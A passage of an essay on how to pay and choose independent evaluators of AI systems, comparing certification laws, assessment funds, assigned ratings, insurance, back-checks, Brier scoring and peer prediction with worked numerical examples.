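| Connecticut | Certify companies in a pilot lasting several years, with up to five approved IVOs | Certification helps in court but is not a complete shield | Became law in spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Set standards and certify developers that met them | Protection from some lawsuits over harm | Failed in 2026 |
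| FRONTIER Act | Assess the largest developers continuously and report to the government | Assessment is compulsory | Bill in the US House |

Virginia has asked a state commission to study the independent verification organization (IVO) model. California's legislature rejected SB 813, which Fathom had backed, but the state adopted a separate framework for IVOs in September.

AI Frontiers objects that in these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition would then reward the verifier that developers like best, which need not be the most accurate one. New York's garages give this worry some support, because they were more lenient when competitors were nearby, even though the state licensed them. A few large IVOs would be much easier to watch than 11,000 garages, but their mistakes would be much harder to detect.

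Legal protection for certified developers makes a certificate worth buying even if nobody believes it. Connecticut's protection is partial, so a certified company still has some reason to care whether its certificate is right. Stronger protection would weaken that reason, but developers will not join a voluntary scheme that offers them nothing.

Approving several IVOs could also allow evaluator shopping, unless each IVO had to report every engagement to the government, including any that ended early. The FRONTIER Act handles this problem better than a voluntary scheme would. It would require an IVO for every developer that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not reject a report before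 anyone else saw it. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did it, this would be a back-check like those in Gujarat, but the bill would not require such checks.

The bill explicitly bans contingent fees in its section on yearly compliance audits, but not in its section on IVOs. The IVO section would instead require the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest regulations within 180 days, and an IVO would have to certify that it had no conflicts as those regulations defined them. The regulations could easily ban contingent fees. Renewals would be harder to address, because the developer would still hire the IVO and the section would not stop the developer from switching to another one.

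The main penalty for an IVO that wrongly passes a client would be losing its licence. Suppose an IVO has three clients, each worth $10 million in future profit, and finds that one of them is unsafe. If it flags the problem and loses the client, it forfeits $10 million. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $30 million. Silence costs it less on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three.

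Lawsuits could add to that penalty, but the bill would largely rule them out. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its own wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Suppose an IVO without immunity also faced $100 million in damages and had a 20 per cent chance of being found out. It would do better to flag if it thought the client was more than about 38 per cent likely to be unsafe. With immunity and the same chance of being found out, it would do better to stay silent even if it were certain the client was unsafe.

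Still, one argument for immunity is that few auditors would accept work that could bankrupt them after an honest mistake. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a small firm could not pay such damages anyway. AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a developer.

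The bill also gives IVOs a useful incentive to flag problems. An IVO whose client proved unsafe could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. A cautious IVO might respond by listing every weakness it could imagine. Curl's maintainers found it hard to pick out serious reports among many weak ones, and a government office reading long defensive reports twice a year could have the same difficulty.

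The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on how many independent verification organizations (IVOs) there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry.

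## Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

A ban on contingent fees still lets a developer choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire it. Some proposals would give those decisions to someone else, and others would pay evaluators for being right. In the worked example, relying parties wanted a flag whenever the chance of failure was above about 9 per cent, but a fee and future business that depended on a pass raised the firm's threshold to 55 per cent. A better design should bring that threshold back towards 9 per cent without giving the firm a new reason to bias its verdict.

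### A common fund for AI assessments

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV, one of the German bodies that now inspect cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) tell this story in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* and want AI companies to set up something similar before a disaster happens.

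Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

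The fund, rather than the developer, would control the assessor's fee and future work. Suppose the fund's managers slightly favour the companies that finance it, so that a harsh report makes an assessor 25 percentage points less likely to get its next $200,000 of work. That costs the assessor $50,000 on average and puts its threshold at 18 per cent, which is twice what relying parties want but still far better than 55 per cent.

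A company could gain such influence by threatening to stop contributing. If five companies paid $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the largest would supply a third of the budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but Koivula and Tlaie's plan relies on companies agreeing to pay.

The fund's assessors would still depend on developers for access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews work reporting that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund would find it hard to punish its own contributors.

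### The American plan to assign credit ratings

In May 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment that would have taken the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured products, such as mortgage-backed securities. Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed it. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) explains how the amendment would have worked.

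An issuer seeking its first rating would have applied to a new board, which would have picked a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation, without considering the issuer's preference. Investor representatives would have held most of the board's seats. The issuer would still have paid, and agencies would have set their own fees unless the board saw a need for rules on fees.

At least once a year, the board would have compared each agency's ratings with other agencies' ratings and with how the securities performed. It could then have given accurate agencies more work. An agency's future business would still have depended on its ratings, but on their accuracy rather than on whether the issuer liked them.

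The plan let an issuer buy extra ratings after the assigned one, and the SEC's later study warned that ratings shopping could therefore continue. How much this matters depends on whether the extra ratings count. Suppose, as before, that honest evaluators each miss a bad product 20 per cent of the time. If a regulator accepts a pass from any evaluator, an issuer that can try three more after the assigned one gets a bad product through 59 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if only the assigned rating counts.

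Congress weakened the plan before it became law. The final text, in the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so the SEC could decide not to set one up.

The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared three options: assigning agencies, changing the programme that gave unhired agencies access to deal data, and paying agencies in other ways. Its only recommendation was that the SEC hold a roundtable. One concern raised in the study was that assignment might not change the market much. The three largest agencies had issued about 94 per cent of outstanding ratings on structured products, so a board looking for experienced agencies might often have chosen the same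 three.

Franken told the Senate in July 2013 that the data programme had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the study. At the roundtable that May, an executive from a smaller agency had supported rotation, while S&P's representative had warned that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. Both firms had a commercial interest in the outcome. The SEC had still not proposed a rule when Franken spoke.

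An SEC advisory committee looked at assignment again in 2019 and 2020 and declined to recommend it, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Capital Markets* (2021). The association, which represents more than 370 companies in the securitisation business, argues that assignment would replace one conflict of interest with another, give government too much control and lower the quality of service. The last objection is the strongest, because an agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well. The Senate's plan partly addressed this problem by linking assignments to past accuracy.

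Nobody ever tried the plan, so its history is better evidence about the politics of assignment than about how well the plan would work. A similar board for AI would have far fewer cases to assign but also few qualified auditors to choose from.

### Insurers

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which the developer would choose and pay the insurer. The insurer would choose and pay an evaluator before selling the policy and again at each renewal.

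Suppose a policy pays up to $2 billion, and the yearly chance of a full claim is 0.5 per cent if the developer's safeguards are sound and 1.5 per cent if they are weak. The insurer should expect claims of $10 million a year with sound safeguards and $30 million with weak ones. If its evaluator wrongly passes weak safeguards, the insurer undercharges by $20 million a year. If the evaluator wrongly fails sound ones, the insurer asks for $20 million a year too much and may lose the customer. The insurer therefore has reason to want an accurate evaluator, not just a lenient or strict one.

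Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for compulsory insurance because developers are unlikely to buy enough by choice. They can't lose more than they own, they are racing for market share, and optimistic founders tend to underestimate rare disasters. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the paper.

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite a fire insurer, founded by Benjamin Franklin in Philadelphia in 1752, that encouraged people to build in brick. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers have an incentive to reduce risk because it lets them offer cheaper policies and win customers, and because every accident they prevent after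 a sale saves them money.

Insurance also makes customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased harm, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce it.

Insurers also want to sell policies. In a new market, they may charge too little to win customers and collect data on losses. They may also wait for claims instead of studying the risk, which is tempting when losses are rare. In the example, even a developer with weak safeguards has about a 93 per cent chance of going five years without a claim, so an underwriter who accepts a poor evaluation will probably look successful for years. Developers can also shop for an insurer that asks few questions.

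The worst disasters would cost far more than any policy pays. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer that wrote the $2 billion policy expects to lose only $2 million, so it has no financial reason to care about the other 99.8 per cent of the expected loss.

Even $2 billion may be more than the market would supply. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would cover several hundred million dollars for a premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that developers probably couldn't buy much more than $500 million of cover. A law that required only about $100 million and allowed exclusions would hide this problem, because insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which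 are subsidiaries that insure only their parent.

Trout would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let captives provide it. To supply the cover, developers could form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), or the government could force insurers to share the risk. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses. But if five developers owned one equally, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million, so each would want the mutual to inspect the other four strictly but go easy on its own inspection.

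Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose what they put up if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require this kind of cover. With hundreds of investors, though, none would have much reason to pay for a thorough audit.

An insurer's stake also depends on how much the law makes the developer pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* says that current American law holds developers liable only if they neglect a well-established precaution that plaintiffs can prove would have prevented the harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's 2025 transparency law limits financial penalties to $1 million. Where developers seldom have to pay, insurers have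 little reason to buy good evaluations. Trout adds that an insurer may find it cheaper to help a client avoid liability than to prevent harm.

Insurers would need help from evaluators in any case. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run or whether claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such claims.

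### Governments, donors and users

The table shows what changes when someone without a stake in selling the system pays for the evaluation.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | When the money arrives | What the developer no longer controls | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | A public agency | Through a yearly budget or a contract | The fee and future work | Political pressure |
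| Philanthropist | The donor, usually from applicants | As a grant in advance | The fee and future work | The donor's own preferences, and money that may stop |
| Users | Each subscriber | As a subscription | The fee and future work | Free riders, and large subscribers with a stake in the verdict |

All three leave the developer in control of access unless a law says otherwise.

Koivula and Tlaie write that philanthropic support has helped to fill the gap so far but is unpredictable and too small. It can also distort verdicts in the opposite direction from a developer's fee. Suppose an alarming report brings the firm in the worked example an extra $30,000 in grants from a donor who is worried about AI. If nothing else depends on the verdict, the firm's threshold falls from 9 to under 4 per cent, and it will hold back systems that relying parties would want.

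Users have a better reason to want accuracy, but each would prefer that someone else pay for it. Suppose a $300,000 test of a medical chatbot would save each of 1,000 clinics $1,000. Together they would save $1 million, but no single clinic would buy the test. The evaluator could sell subscriptions and show its results only to subscribers, but then patients and outside critics could not see them. The SEC pointed out that this secrecy may also make conflicts of interest harder to detect.

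In the formal model in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013), ratings are more accurate when investors order them than when issuers do, because investors give the agency more reason to work. But investors also order ratings that are not worth their cost, so it is unclear which arrangement is better overall.

### Back-checks and planted failures

Another approach leaves the developer as the client and makes mistakes easier to catch. In the worked example, a wrongful pass had a 10 per cent chance of being exposed. If a second evaluator repeats one assessment in five, chosen at random, and always finds the fault, that chance rises to 28 per cent. The firm's threshold falls from 55 to about 21 per cent, even though its fee and future business still depend on a pass.

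Back-checks can also make an evaluator too cautious. If the firm's pay did not depend on the verdict, the same checks would lower its threshold from 9 to about 3 per cent, because they would make a wrongful pass riskier for the firm without changing what it loses from a false alarm. The second evaluator should therefore repeat some assessments that ended in a flag, and the firm should lose something if it raised a false alarm.

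A client can also plant failures it already knows about. Data vendors' test questions usually check whether an annotator gives the expected answer, but a vendor could instead plant tasks that have no good answer and check whether the annotator reports them.

In the earlier example of a garbled prompt, an annotator expected $13.50 if she finished the flawed task and $7.50 if she reported it. Suppose the platform pays the full $15 whenever she reports a planted flaw and nothing if she submits an answer to it. She can't tell planted flaws from natural ones. If s is the share of flawed tasks that the platform planted, she earns more by reporting when

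15s + 7.5(1 − s) > 13.5(1 − s)

which holds once s is above two in seven. If 20 tasks in a batch of 1,000 are naturally flawed, the platform needs to plant only nine more. At $15 each, they cost $135, less than 1 per cent of what the batch costs in pay.

The method fails if annotators learn to recognise the planted tasks. It is also harder to use in an audit. A regulator could plant a fictitious safety incident in a developer's records to see whether the auditor asks about it, but the developer would have to cooperate and could warn the auditor.

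### Paying for an honest probability

A verdict of "pass" or "fail" hides how sure the evaluator was. A client can instead ask for the probability that a system will fail a later test, and pay according to how close that probability comes to the result. The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge weather forecasts, is the square of the gap:

(x − o)²

where x is the stated probability and o is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

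An evaluator who believes that the probability of failure is p can expect an average score of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her choice of x doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when x equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes. Suppose a client pays $10,000 minus $10,000 times the score, and the evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of failure.

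| Probability she states | Pay if the system fails | Pay if it doesn't | Average pay, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 10% | $1,900 | $9,900 | $7,500 |
| 30% | $5,100 | $9,100 | $7,900 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

However, the reward for honesty is small. She loses only $400 by saying 10 per cent instead of 30. If the lower figure would win her $200,000 of future business, the client would have to multiply the stakes by 500, to $5 million, to offset that gain. A scoring rule therefore works best when the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

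It also needs a result that arrives reasonably soon. An evaluator who reports zero risk of a disaster that has a one-in-1,000 chance loses only one cent on average. It would be more useful to ask about events that happen often enough to score, such as whether a second red team will get past a safeguard within 40 hours. The client must arrange that test even for systems the evaluator flags. Otherwise a developer may withdraw a flagged system, and nobody will learn whether the warning was right.

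### Questions with no known answer

Some judgements, such as whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, can never be checked against a clear result. In such cases, peer prediction can base people's pay on how their answers compare with one another's. One method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks each person for an opinion and for a guess at how many others will share it. It rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

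Suppose 100 experts judge a safety plan. On average they predict that 10 per cent will call it inadequate, but 25 per cent do. The method scores each opinion by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "Inadequate" scores ln(25/10), or about 0.92, and "adequate" scores ln(75/90), or about −0.18. The critics earn more although they are a minority. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions of the others' opinions. The critics would have earned less if they had been paid simply for agreeing with others, like the annotator whose two colleagues missed a flaw.

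Honest answers earn more because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. An expert who has noticed a weakness has reason to think that others noticed it too, and that those who missed it will underestimate how many saw it. But this works only if she expects most of the others to answer honestly.

Collusion can defeat this method. Suppose 20 of the 25 critics agree to say "adequate" because they hope for work from the developer. Only 5 per cent now say "inadequate", half the predicted share, so the five honest critics score −0.69 and may join the others next time. The 20 give up some of their survey pay, but a consulting contract could be worth far more.

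Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes this method for a government scheme to insure developers against disasters that private insurers won't cover. The government would charge developers a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To limit collusion, it would require most respondents to be independent, fine colluders and reward whistleblowers. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even without collusion, it measures what experts believe, and they may all be wrong.

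### Why a flat fee is not enough

The strongest argument for letting pay depend on results is that clients can't easily see how much effort an evaluator puts in. An evaluator who receives the same fee whatever the result can skip the work and write something plausible.

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh model this problem using a rating agency that judges whether a project is good or bad. If the agency does no work, its rating is right half the time. The harder it works, the more often it is right, but investors cannot observe how hard it works. In their one-period model, an agency paid in advance makes no effort.

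Suppose half of all projects are good, and good projects succeed 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent. The agency can raise its accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent by working. The table compares three ways of paying it $100,000, assuming for now that it reports what it finds.

| When the agency gets $100,000 | Average pay without work | Average pay with work | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|
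| Always | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| If it approves the project | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| If it approves the project and the project succeeds | $32,500 | $42,500 | $10,000 |

Pay that depends on approval gives a rating agency no more reason to work than a flat fee does, unless the pay also depends on the project's later success. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show that paying the agency only when a project it approved succeeds is best when good projects are common enough. When good projects are rare, paying only for a low rating is better. Under both contracts, the agency never gets paid for approving a project that fails.

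If the agency could lie, it would earn even more under the last contract by approving every project without examining it. Projects succeed 65 per cent of the time, so it would collect $65,000 on average. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find that the best fees change when lying is possible, but their other main results hold.

The Brier score can reward both work and honesty. Before testing, the evaluator in the earlier example put the chance of failure at 30 per cent and expected to earn $7,900. Suppose testing would move her estimate to either 10 or 90 per cent. In either case she would then expect to earn $9,100, so she gains by testing if it costs her less than $1,200.

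Outcome-based pay also affects how evaluators handle their mistakes. In a two-period version of the model, an agency has the strongest incentive to make its first rating carefully if it is paid only when its second rating agrees with the first and the project's outcome confirms both. But an agency that got the first rating wrong would then have no reason to work on a revision. The best compromise still pays too little for corrections, so the agency is slow to admit errors. AI developers update their models often, so an AI auditor's contract should pay separately for reassessments.

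The fees in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model represent reputation rather than literal payments, since an agency with an accurate record can charge more later. The model leaves out ratings shopping and assumes that the issuer knows no more about its project than anyone else. AI developers usually know much more about their systems than an auditor does, which makes it harder to tell whether a wrong verdict came from laziness or from missing evidence.

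### Matching the design to the evaluator

Because annotators complete many small tasks, planted failures are inexpensive and informative. A vendor could pay annotators by the hour, plant some flawed tasks and some sound tasks that look odd, and add a bonus for telling them apart. Peer prediction would be riskier, because workers already warn one another about buggy tasks in online groups and could use those groups to agree on answers. Assigning an evaluator through an outside board makes little sense for a $15 task.

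Red-teamers who work for bounties need a neutral judge to decide which findings count, and a retainer to pay for slow investigations. Planting known weaknesses in a system can show how far to trust a clean report. Suppose a developer plants ten, and a red team finds seven of them along with 14 that nobody knew about. If the team is equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 20 unknown weaknesses, and about six remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since developers can only plant the kinds of weakness they have thought of.

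An audit of a frontier developer is rare, expensive and hard to check, so it matters most who chooses the auditor. A public body could assign one and pay it from a compulsory levy on developers. For a $1 million audit, it might pay $800,000 on delivery and hold back $200,000 for a year, to be paid according to the scores of ten forecasts. Reporting a 30 per cent doubt as 10 per cent would then cost the auditor only $800 per forecast, but an assigned auditor would also have much less to gain by doing so.

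The public body could order a full repeat of one in five audits, which would add about $200,000 to the average cost of an audit. Insurance could supplement this for insurable losses. None of this would work unless the law also required developers to give the assigned auditor access.
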